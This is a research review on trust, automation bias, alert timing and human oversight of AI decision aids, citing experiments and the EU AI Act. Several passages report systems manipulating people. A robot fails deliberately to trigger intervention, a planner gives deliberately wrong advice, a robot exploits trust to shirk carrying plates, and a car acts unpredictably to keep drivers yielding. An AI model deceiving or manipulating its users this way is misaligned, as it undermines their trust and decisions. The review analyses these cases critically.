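The most direct evidence on timing and trust comes from *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026). In an experiment between April and December 2024, 50 American pharmacists checked whether the pills in a vial matched the prescription. In one set of 100 trials, they could see the AI's assessment from the start. In another, the AI interrupted only if it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision. Pharmacists learned the right answer after each trial and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

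Timing mattered most when the AI wrongly rejected a correctly filled vial. Trust fell by 18.1 points when the AI interrupted a pharmacist who had rightly accepted the vial, and by 16.0 points when the AI showed its wrong assessment from the start. It fell by only 10.8 points when the pharmacist had also wrongly rejected the vial and the AI therefore stayed silent, though this estimate is imprecise. Most of the loss came from the error itself, and the interruption added about two points. The AI interrupted only when it disagreed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of interruption from that of contradiction.

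The researchers chose images on which the AI was right only 79% of the time. Its normal accuracy is 98.5%, but even then most of its interruptions could be unnecessary. Suppose that 1% of vials contain the wrong pills and that a pharmacist working alone catches 90% of these errors. In 10,000 vials, the AI would interrupt about 10 times to point out an error the pharmacist had missed and about 149 times to question a correct decision, so only 6% of its interruptions would be useful. The share would be 25% for a pharmacist who catches only half of the errors, so the more skilled pharmacist gets a larger proportion of false alarms from the same AI.

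## Models that decide when to recommend

If needless alerts make people less responsive to later ones, a decision-support system could account for this effect before it issues a recommendation. Suppose following a reminder today is worth 1 unit and following a warning next week is worth 20. The person currently follows 80% of recommendations, but an unwelcome reminder would reduce this to 70%. Sending the reminder gains an expected 0.8 units today and loses 2 next week, so the system should not send it. A system that considers one case at a time would send it because it would count only today's gain.

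### Trust as a state

One approach is to penalize the system for interrupting. The AI assistant in *PASK* (2026) chooses at each step between silence, a quick explanation and fuller help, and its objective penalizes help that is unnecessary or badly timed. *PRISM* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents, which should speak only if the person probably needs help and is likely to accept it. Such a penalty discourages needless advice, but it doesn't predict how the person will respond next time.

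Another approach is to plan around imperfect compliance. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) assumes that a person follows recommendations at some fixed rate and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The best advice can then differ from the plan that would be best if followed fully. For example, a two-step plan might be worth 10 and a one-step plan 6, with each worth nothing unless the person follows every step. For someone who follows half of all advice, the two-step plan is worth 2.5 on average and the one-step plan is worth 3. Because the compliance rate is fixed, the model leaves out the possibility that needless advice makes people comply less.

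A third group of models treats trust as a state, meaning a quantity that carries over from one decision to the next and that each recommendation can change. The system then works through the same steps at every decision:

1. It estimates the person's current trust, usually from what they have done so far.
2. For each action it could take, it predicts how likely the person is to comply and what will happen.
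3. It predicts how that outcome will change the person's trust.
4. It chooses the action with the best expected total over many decisions, not just this one.

Because nobody can observe trust directly, many of these models use partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard mathematical framework for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden.

Some evidence from human participants supports selective advice, though this approach doesn't depend on modelling trust. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a system that advises people only when doing so is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with constant advice and responded more positively to the advice they received.

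### Two earlier models tested on people

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, modelled a robot clearing three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in. The glass carried both the largest reward for success (3 points) and the largest penalty for failure (9 points). The researchers first fitted the model to data from 222 people, who rated their trust after every object.

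The study then compared two robots. One ignored trust and went for the glass first, because it was worth the most. The other planned with the trust model, starting with the bottles, where a failure would carry no penalty, and leaving the glass until last. In an online experiment, 201 people watched videos of the robot and stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when it used the trust model. In a test with a real robot and 20 people, participants never stepped in for the can when the robot used the trust model, and stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

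Both robots always succeeded, so every intervention was a case of under-reliance. The experiments therefore tested only whether a robot can overcome under-reliance, and they don't show that it needs to estimate trust to do so. A robot that simply started with the safest object would have behaved much the same, and average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. In the data used to build the model, including trust improved predictions of people's choices only slightly, even though it gave the model more parameters.

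Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, studied a robot that advised people whether to wear light or heavy armour before searching a building for gunmen. The advice was right 70% of the time. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but anyone who met a gunman while wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds. The system always gave a recommendation, but it varied how much supporting information it showed, based on its estimates of the person's trust and workload.

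The researchers fitted the model to data from 196 people and estimated that 87% of them began with high trust. In the fitted model, people with high trust followed the advice 98% of the time and people with low trust almost never did, so the trust state adds little information beyond whether the person is currently complying.

Early compliance with the robot's recommendations to wear light armour was unwise. A person who followed them would meet gunmen 30% of the time and lose an average of 9 seconds per building (3 + 0.3 × 20), compared with 7 seconds in heavy armour. Without further information, people should have ignored this advice every time, but nobody had told them how often the robot was wrong.

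In tests with two further groups of 100 and 97 people, participants decided most accurately when the display always showed the most information and fastest when it always showed less. The adaptive versions fell between these fixed displays on both measures, so designers could use them to choose a compromise between speed and accuracy.

### Breaks for construction workers

By contrast, in the 2026 model of construction work by Mollabagher and colleagues, the system decides whether to recommend a break. The model's two states are the worker's trust, *T*, and the worker's health. Health loss, the shortfall from a healthy baseline, runs from 0 to 1.

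At each interval, the system compares the health loss with a threshold. If the loss is above the threshold, the system recommends a break with some probability, called the recommendation frequency. The system's designers, or a learning algorithm, choose both numbers. The worker follows a recommendation with probability *T*, and the health loss then changes by a fixed factor:

- next loss = recovery factor × current loss, if the worker takes the break
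- next loss = worsening factor × current loss, if not

Trust then rises or falls by a fixed step, depending on whether the next loss reaches the worker's sensitivity threshold, the level at which the worker considers a health problem real. After a recommendation, trust rises if the loss reaches the threshold and falls if it doesn't. If the system made no recommendation, the reverse happens.

The system tries to minimise the total cost over time, with later costs counting for slightly less. In each interval,

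cost = *λ* × next health loss + (1 − *λ*) × cost of any break taken

where *λ* is the weight on health and 1 − *λ* the weight on productivity.

### A worked example

The paper's simulations use a recovery factor of 0.7 and a worsening factor of 1.2. One of the simulated workers has a sensitivity threshold of 0.2 and a trust step of 0.1. The figures below are derived from the paper's equations for this worker and do not appear in the paper.

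| Health loss now | System | Worker | Next health loss | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Recommends a break | Follows | 0.07 | −0.1 |
| 0.10 | Recommends a break | Ignores | 0.12 | −0.1 |
| 0.10 | Stays silent | – | 0.12 | +0.1 |
| 0.25 | Recommends a break | Follows | 0.175 | −0.1 |
| 0.25 | Recommends a break | Ignores | 0.30 | +0.1 |
| 0.25 | Stays silent | – | 0.30 | −0.1 |
| 0.35 | Recommends a break | Follows | 0.245 | +0.1 |
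| 0.35 | Recommends a break | Ignores | 0.42 | +0.1 |
| 0.35 | Stays silent | – | 0.42 | −0.1 |

At a loss of 0.10, a recommendation lowers trust whether or not the worker follows it, because the loss stays below 0.2 either way. At 0.35, a recommendation always raises trust. In between, from about 0.17 to 0.29, the effect depends on what the worker does. Since the worker follows with probability *T*, the expected change in trust is

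0.1 × (1 − *T*) − 0.1 × *T* = 0.1 × (1 − 2*T*)

At a loss of 0.25, a recommendation therefore changes trust by an average of −0.08 if trust is 0.9 and +0.04 if trust is 0.3.

High initial trust thus leads to early compliance, which then erodes that trust. Suppose the worker starts with trust of 0.9 and a loss of 0.25, and the system recommends a break in each of the next four intervals. If the worker takes all four, the loss falls to 0.06, but trust falls to 0.5, and the worker will ignore half of the recommendations that follow. A distrustful worker, with trust of 0.3, will probably ignore the first recommendation, and the loss will rise to 0.30. Because the worker's health has worsened, trust then rises to 0.4, and the next recommendation will raise it again whether or not the worker follows it.

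The example also shows that the model treats a needless warning the same as one that worked. At a loss of 0.10, the worker would have stayed below 0.2 without a break. At 0.25, the break prevented the loss from reaching 0.30. Trust falls by the same amount in both cases because the equation uses only the worker's actual health afterwards, not what it would have been without the break. Following a recommendation increases trust only if the worker is still unwell afterwards.

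This may be realistic, because workers who rest and then feel fine can't observe what would have happened if they had carried on, and may well conclude that the break was unnecessary. But they also know how they felt when the recommendation arrived, and the model doesn't include that. If trust depended instead on how large the loss would have become without a break, a recommendation at 0.25 would raise trust whether or not the worker followed it.

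At a health loss of 0.25, a recommendation still damages trust less on average than silence does. Silence would certainly lower trust by 0.1, while a recommendation lowers it by 0.08 on average, even at trust of 0.9. Silence builds trust only when the worker is well enough not to need a break. In this model, frequent breaks at low levels of health loss damage trust, but a system can avoid this by spacing out its recommendations. If a worker with a health loss of 0.17 takes a recommended break and the system then stays silent for two intervals, the health loss goes to 0.12, 0.14 and back to 0.17. Trust falls once and rises twice, so it ends 0.1 higher.

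### Planning two intervals ahead or many

Mollabagher and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the threshold and frequency. One, a short-horizon policy, calculates the best choice for the next two intervals and recalculates as the worker's health and trust change. The other uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions in a simulator and learns which lead to the lowest penalty over a long period. The simulations weighted health and productivity equally and set the penalty for a break at 0.2.

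With these settings, a break adds a weighted cost of 0.1 and reduces the weighted health cost in the next interval by a quarter of the current loss. The reduction therefore exceeds the added cost within one interval only if the loss is above 0.4. Over a longer period, an early break has a much larger benefit because it reduces every later loss. Without breaks, a loss of 0.10 grows to 0.62 in ten intervals, but a single break at the start keeps it to 0.36.

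The two policies behaved in broadly opposite ways for workers who started with a loss of 0.2 and trust of 0.5. The short-horizon policy made no recommendations to workers with a low sensitivity threshold or a small trust step, and always recommended a break to those with high values of both. The learned policy generally recommended breaks more often, and at lower levels of health loss, to the first group. It was more cautious with the second group, perhaps because a few unnecessary recommendations could quickly destroy their trust.

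For the worker in the example above, the short-horizon policy at first made no recommendations. According to the equations, after three intervals without one, the loss would be 0.35 and trust would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, so the worker would ignore most recommendations just when a break had become important. The policy eventually started recommending breaks, and both health and trust recovered. The learned policy recommended breaks from the beginning, which gradually built trust and steadily improved health.

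For a similar worker with a trust step of 0.2, the learned policy did worse at first on both health and trust, then overtook the short-horizon policy. It had a lower total cost for most types of worker, including when the researchers changed the starting conditions or repeated the training. The short-horizon policy was still competitive and did better for some types.

The paper is inconsistent about who benefits most from long-range planning. According to its introduction, it is workers whose trust changes in large steps. In its results, however, the policies differ little when both the trust step and the sensitivity threshold are large, and the benefit appears to be greater for less sensitive workers.

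It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from managing trust. A policy that plans further ahead would recommend earlier breaks even if trust never changed, because it accounts for how untreated health problems grow. Separating the two effects would require testing a long-range policy that ignores trust, which the study did not include.

### What the simulations assume

No construction worker has used this system. All the results come from simulations, and a laboratory test with workers is future work. The simulations show what a system should do if frequent needless advice reduces trust, but they cannot show that it does, because the researchers built that assumption into the equations.

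Experiments with people, including the trust measurements and clinical alert data in the previous two sections, support the model's general idea but not its exact rule. In the model, trust rises and falls by equal amounts, whereas people usually lose trust faster than they regain it. In the study by Oh and colleagues, for instance, a single overstep left average trust at 3.43 out of 5, down from 4.43, even after the agent had behaved properly again.

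The system would also need estimates of the worker's current trust, sensitivity threshold and trust step, which may be hard to get. Srinivasan and Thomason could estimate trust only poorly from records of people's behaviour. The threshold and trust step would be needed in advance, because the researchers trained a separate policy for each of 121 types of worker. Training each policy took 1,000 simulated episodes of 30 intervals, or about 15 working years at one interval an hour. A system therefore could not learn such a policy from one real worker and would depend on the equations being right.

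The health equation is also a simplification. It multiplies the current loss, so a worker who starts in perfect health stays that way forever, no matter how hot it gets.

### Whose interest the policy serves

The system in this model balances the worker's health against lost working time, so it does not recommend a break every time one would be good for the worker, though the worker may assume it does. The weight *λ* reflects the priorities of whoever runs the system. The worker does not choose it but bears the health loss whatever its value. With equal weights, the benefit of a break outweighs the lost working time within one interval if the health loss is above 0.4. If health has a weight of 75%, that threshold drops to 0.13. If it has a weight of 25%, the benefit never outweighs the lost time within one interval, even at the maximum health loss.

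Trust affects the cost function only by leading to compliance, which takes up working time. A recommendation would sharply raise the trust of workers with a low sensitivity threshold and a large trust step. Mollabagher and colleagues explain that the short-horizon policy makes no recommendations to these workers because greater trust would lead them to take more breaks. An employer might accept that reasoning, but a worker who learned of it would have good reason to object.

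However, a system that ignores trust and warns about every small risk still changes people's trust, and may leave them unprotected when a serious warning arrives. Holding back trivial warnings so that people heed important ones can serve the worker as well as the employer.

One way to judge whether a system's influence is acceptable is to ask what causes people to trust it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a common standard, under which trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A system that earns trust by making few needless recommendations meets this standard. The robot that cleared the plastic bottles first partly meets it, because its successes were real, but they are weak evidence that it can handle a wine glass.

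Another simulation by Chen and colleagues is harder to classify. They gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass and allowed it to fail on purpose with any object. If the person let the robot pick up the can, which suggested high trust, its best policy was to fail deliberately with the bottles so that the person would step in before it got to the glass. Attempting the glass would lose an average of 7.8 points, while a deliberate failure lost 0.3. Failing deliberately therefore raises the expected score if it makes the person more than about 4 percentage points more likely to step in.

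This policy scored better than one that maximised trust (an average of −1.36 points against −1.65), and it brought trust closer to what the robot deserved. But it relied on deceiving the person, and it would stop working if the person knew that the failures were deliberate. The researchers considered failure as a signal because the robot arm could not speak. A decision-support system can tell the user that it is unreliable on a particular task. Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on people.

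Manipulation can also result from a mistaken assumption about users. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) describes a simulation in which a robot advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each of 15 sites. When the planning software assumed that distrustful people do the opposite of what they are told, it gave them deliberately wrong advice, which kept their trust low and their behaviour predictable. With an accurate robot and initial trust of 0.33, average trust fell to 0.22. When the software assumed that distrustful people use their own judgement, the manipulation disappeared and trust rose to 0.48.

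Adding a reward for gaining trust largely corrected the behaviour, but final trust was only 0.35. The correction made the team's results about 8% worse if people really did the opposite of the advice, and about 6% better if they used their own judgement.

In these examples, the person and the machine share a goal. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) considers what happens when their goals differ. A person and a robot both want plates on the table, but each prefers the other to carry them. The robot can carry two plates at a time but brings only one, so the person concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches the next two. Exploiting the person's uncertainty in this way raises the robot's score from 2.4 to 2.8, lowers the person's from 4 to 2, and leaves three plates on the table instead of four. The robot misleads because it is maximising its own score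 against a person who trusts it, not because anyone programmed it to mislead. Losey and Sadigh suggest that this behaviour could help people who rely too much on an assistive robot and need encouragement to do more themselves.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) measured what people think of a machine that manages their behaviour in this way. Thirty people drove in a simulator while an automated car repeatedly tried to merge into their lane. The car gave no recommendations, but its design involved a similar trade-off between trust and compliance. One version behaved predictably, and drivers learned that they could refuse to let it in. A second was deliberately unpredictable, which kept drivers cautious. A third switched between the two, becoming unpredictable when too few of its merges succeeded or when drivers seemed to expect it to give way.

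| Version of the car | Trust (median, out of 7) | Comfort (median, out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 |
| Switching | 3 | 4 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 |

The switching car made drivers yield about as much as the unpredictable car did and lost less of their trust, though drivers trusted the predictable car most. The researchers counted this as a success because their aim, which the drivers had not chosen, was to keep drivers giving way.

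## Explanations, displays, training and oversight rules

Designers and employers can also use explanations and displays to help people evaluate advice, and warnings, training and accountability to make them check it more often. Like the order of advice, any of these can also change how people respond to correct advice.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation of a single output usually lists the facts that raised or lowered it. In theory, people can compare this list with the evidence and notice the system's mistakes.

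Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested this idea on 218 people in August and September 2022. Participants read the CVs of six job applicants, saw an algorithm's suitability score for each and then gave their own. Three of the algorithm's scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a chart showing how five factors, such as English skills, affected each score.

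The charts for the wrong scores contained mistakes that anyone could check. One showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the CV listed an above-average grade. Even so, people with charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people without them. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference. People with charts also felt they understood the algorithm better.

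The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. Whether people had charts accounted for about 3% of the variation in how far they moved from the wrong scores. The main test, of whether charts would make wrong scores seem more surprising, found no effect.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied why explanations can persuade. In March 2025, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. About half also received explanations, which made the AI seem more transparent.

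People who found the AI more transparent tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with more switches from a right answer to wrong advice. The figures below show how many standard deviations such switches changed by when perceived transparency was one standard deviation higher.

| Path from perceived transparency | Switches to wrong advice |
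|---|---|
| Direct | −0.26 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.21 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.22 |
| Total | +0.17 |

Transparency had the same total association with switches to correct advice (+0.17). However, only the explanations were randomly assigned. Participants answered the questions about transparency, trust and responsibility after the task, so those who had often followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify doing so. The figures also imply that the explanations themselves increased harmful switches by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

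Explanations can improve decisions even if they make people more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they followed went from 60.0% to 62.3%, which could be due to chance.

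Explanations raised final accuracy by about 3 percentage points, mainly because most of the advice was right. If people responded the same way to a weaker AI, explanations would reduce accuracy only when the AI was right less than a third of the time. The gain may not be typical, because Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved performance but explanations added no further improvement.

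### Explanations that expose errors

Some explanations seem to help people catch mistakes. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) studied a tool that recommends whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Twenty-three healthcare professionals judged five invented cases with the tool's score alone, then five more with the score and an explanation. The explanation showed which factors had influenced the score and how the tool had rated earlier patients, including some it got wrong.

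In each set of five, the tool wrongly recommended sending one patient home. It considered only the severity of COVID-19, but these patients needed admission because of complications linked to their cancer treatment. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias but also made some participants rely on the tool too much, by confirming what they already believed.

This is weak evidence that explanations expose errors, because it compares people's responses to two different patients, and the second error may have been easier to spot. Participants also all saw the cases in the same order, so they had more practice by the time they received explanations.

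Two other findings suggest that explanations reduce over-reliance when they give people a reason to doubt the answer. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance when trust was high.

The charts of job applicants also contained reasons for doubt, but people had to compare each bar with the CV to find them. Anyone who skipped this step saw only that the score came with reasons. Expertise may matter too, because a cancer specialist can notice that a list of factors omits a dangerous complication. An explanation is therefore more likely to expose an error if the flaw is easy to see and the person knows enough to recognise it, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

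### Showing the situation or the action

A display can show people what is happening or what to do about it. Sarter and Schroeder compared the two in a 2001 paper, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches, most of them with ice on the wings or tail. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that gave instructions for responding. A wrong display was dangerous because a stall caused by ice on the tail and a wing stall require roughly opposite recovery actions.

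Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. Inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid, especially when they had a command display or the icing conditions were unfamiliar. By one measure, pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

The aid was right 70% of the time. If those stall rates held throughout the experiment, pilots with an aid would have stalled in about 39% of cases, more often than pilots without one. At the same rates, an aid would have to be right at least 83% of the time to reduce stalls.

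Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That standard may be too strict. A command saves time in an emergency, and a very accurate aid could do more good that way than its rare errors do harm. A status display leaves the pilot to choose the response, which gives them a chance to notice a mistake. But that chance is small if the display is wrong about ice on the tail, which pilots often cannot see.

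According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey also found in their 2010 review that automation bias tends to be greater when aids recommend specific actions than when they support analysis.

A newer approach withholds the recommendation and instead gives feedback on each answer the user proposes. De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025), in *Can Less Be More?*, compared this approach with ordinary recommendations for treating children's broken forearms. The participants were 11 physicians and 10 medical students, and the system was wrong in a quarter of the cases. The effect of the design did not differ significantly between the two groups. According to the paper, the students did worse without a recommendation on the cases the system got wrong, but a note to the results table implies the opposite. The experiment therefore doesn't show which design is safer.

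### Showing how confident the system is

If people know only how often a system is right overall, they can't tell which recommendations to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a remedy in another icing experiment. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

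Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The last result is especially relevant to premature compliance because it shows that a display can help people recover after acting on bad advice.

The 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that this approach can also work with language models, since physicians scored higher when they saw a rating of how much they could rely on each recommendation. Professionals seem to want such information. In the study by Wysocki and colleagues, 22 of 23 participants wanted to know how uncertain the tool was, and 20 wanted to know which factors had influenced it.

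A confidence display helps people tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones only if the system tends to report lower confidence when it is wrong. If the system is overconfident, the display could lead people to follow more of its mistakes.

### Splitting advice by type of evidence

A display can also convey uncertainty by showing whether different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. In the used-car experiment, some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the car's specifications. Mishra and colleagues hoped that disagreement between these verdicts would prompt people to look more carefully.

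| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

Separate verdicts made people follow more of both right and wrong advice. Final accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Even with both additions, people barely improved at telling right advice from wrong. The share of right advice they followed was higher than the share of wrong advice by 11.6 points with the overall verdict alone and by 12.8 points with both additions.

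The separate verdicts changed people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed. People took agreement as support for the AI's advice, but disagreement did not make them more cautious.

In this experiment, ignoring disagreement was reasonable. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, though participants had no way of knowing this. In a real system, agreement may well be a sign that the advice is right, and giving weight to it could then improve decisions. The experiment shows that visible agreement persuades people, but not whether it would mislead them in practice.

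Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the system's reliability, but they have not tested either idea. More detail alone may not be enough. In a hiring experiment, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (*Check the box!*, 2023) found that people chose equally well whether a dashboard gave each applicant one overall score or three separate ratings.

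### Warnings, training and accountability

The hiring experiment also tested whether instructions make people check more. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Some participants read a warning that similar systems make errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information. Others read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A control group received only basic instructions.

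| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first job | Right choices, first job (out of 5) | Right choices, second job (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Notice of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The warning increased checking on some measures but did not significantly improve people's choices. The control group already chose so well that there was little room for improvement, and the experiment was too small to detect modest effects. But people who read the warning rated their own decisions more highly than the control group did (4.26 versus 3.72 out of 5). A warning may make people more confident without making them more accurate.

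Kupfer and colleagues nevertheless recommend such warnings to improve decisions, mainly because participants who checked more also chose better. But careful people may do both, so this does not show that making someone check more would improve their choices.

The notice of responsibility made people feel more responsible, but did not significantly change how much they checked or how well they chose. Accountability had helped in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 experiment. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which accountability helped when people had to justify how they decided, but not when they had to justify the result. This doesn't fully explain their finding, because their participants expected questions about their reasoning. Another possibility is that everyone in a laboratory expects to be judged, so the notice added little.

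Experiencing a system's failures may be more effective than being warned about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite two experiments, from 2006 and 2008, in which people checked more after encountering a system's errors, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts. An employer could maintain the effect by occasionally planting errors and seeing who catches them, as *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes. But failures also lower trust, so training that includes too many of them could lead people to reject correct advice.

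Training can also reduce commission errors without reducing omission errors, as it did in Skitka's experiment with co-pilots. People can question an instruction in front of them, but they can catch an event the system misses only if they keep watching without a prompt.

### What Article 14 requires

Some laws rely on people to catch a system's mistakes. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

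Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they might rely on the system automatically or too much. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

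Awareness is a modest requirement and may not be enough. The warning in the hiring experiment made people more aware of possible errors but did not significantly improve their choices. Adding a second person doesn't guarantee better oversight either, as Skitka's pairs of students showed. Those pairs worked together, though, and two people who check separately may do better.

### Can people do what oversight laws ask?

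In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid blame when something goes wrong.

Newer experiments support the first part of this objection. In the used-car experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Mishra and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Even when the scores were accurate, participants in the study by Hunsicker and colleagues moved an average of about 15 points away from them.

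Sometimes operators have no real chance to check a system's recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli analysts approved targets proposed by an AI system called Lavender after looking at some of them for only a few seconds. They argue that if operators had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. A law that requires human approval without also requiring enough time to check would not solve this problem.

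Defenders of oversight can reply that it is still possible and that these failures show what overseers need. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that effective overseers need the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. Someone with a few seconds to approve a decision lacks at least the access to information.

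People can also catch some errors without help. Hunsicker and colleagues found that participants moved about 27 points away from the wrong scores and 15 from the accurate ones, although nobody had told them which were wrong. But the errors were large and all in the same direction, so this doesn't show that people would notice subtler ones.

Oversight also has purposes other than correcting individual decisions. Someone has to be able to shut down a system that breaks, and a rejected job applicant may want an explanation from a person who had the power to decide otherwise. Neither purpose requires the overseer to be more accurate than the system on every case.

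Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove that oversight works. Green proposes that before agencies use a system, they should have to show evidence that people can oversee it effectively. Defenders could accept this, since Article 14 already requires that effective oversight be possible. The two sides would still disagree about systems for which nobody has good evidence.

### When the system is usually right

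Human review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more wrong recommendations than they spoil right ones:

*w* × (1 − *a*) > *r* × *a*

Here *a* is the system's accuracy, *w* the share of its wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects and *r* the share of its right ones that the reviewer overrides. In the used-car experiment, people who received separate verdicts and explanations corrected 35.4% of the wrong advice and overrode 22.6% of the right advice. Out of 100 cases, they corrected about 9 errors and introduced about 17, so they got 67% right, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI. At those rates, human review would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than 61% of the time.

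The table shows how many right recommendations a reviewer who catches 35.4% of errors can override before review becomes harmful.

| System's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Largest share of right advice the reviewer can override |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 89 | 11.8% |
| 90% | 35 | 3.9% |
| 95% | 18 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% |

Real reviewers would probably override an accurate system less often, but they might also catch fewer of its errors. With a system that is 95% accurate and the override rates from the used-car experiment, review would still do more good than harm if following a wrong recommendation were more than about 12 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The ratio could be that high in cancer diagnosis, but would not be in pricing used cars.

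When a system is right in 95 of 100 cases, a remedy that makes people doubt all its advice will usually lower accuracy. Confidence levels are more promising because they can direct people's attention to the cases that need it. Suppose the system marks 10 of the 100 cases as uncertain, and those 10 include an average of 2.5 of its five errors. It is then right in 75% of the uncertain cases. A person who decides those cases without following the system, and is right 85% of the time, raises overall accuracy from 95% to 96%. If the same person decided all 100 cases alone with 85% accuracy, overall accuracy would be 10 points lower than the system's.

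The other 2.5 errors are among the 90 cases in which the system is confident, so a person who reviews only uncertain cases will never see them. Checking a random sample of the confident cases would catch few of these errors, but it would show whether they were becoming more common, which might not be apparent from the system's own confidence levels.
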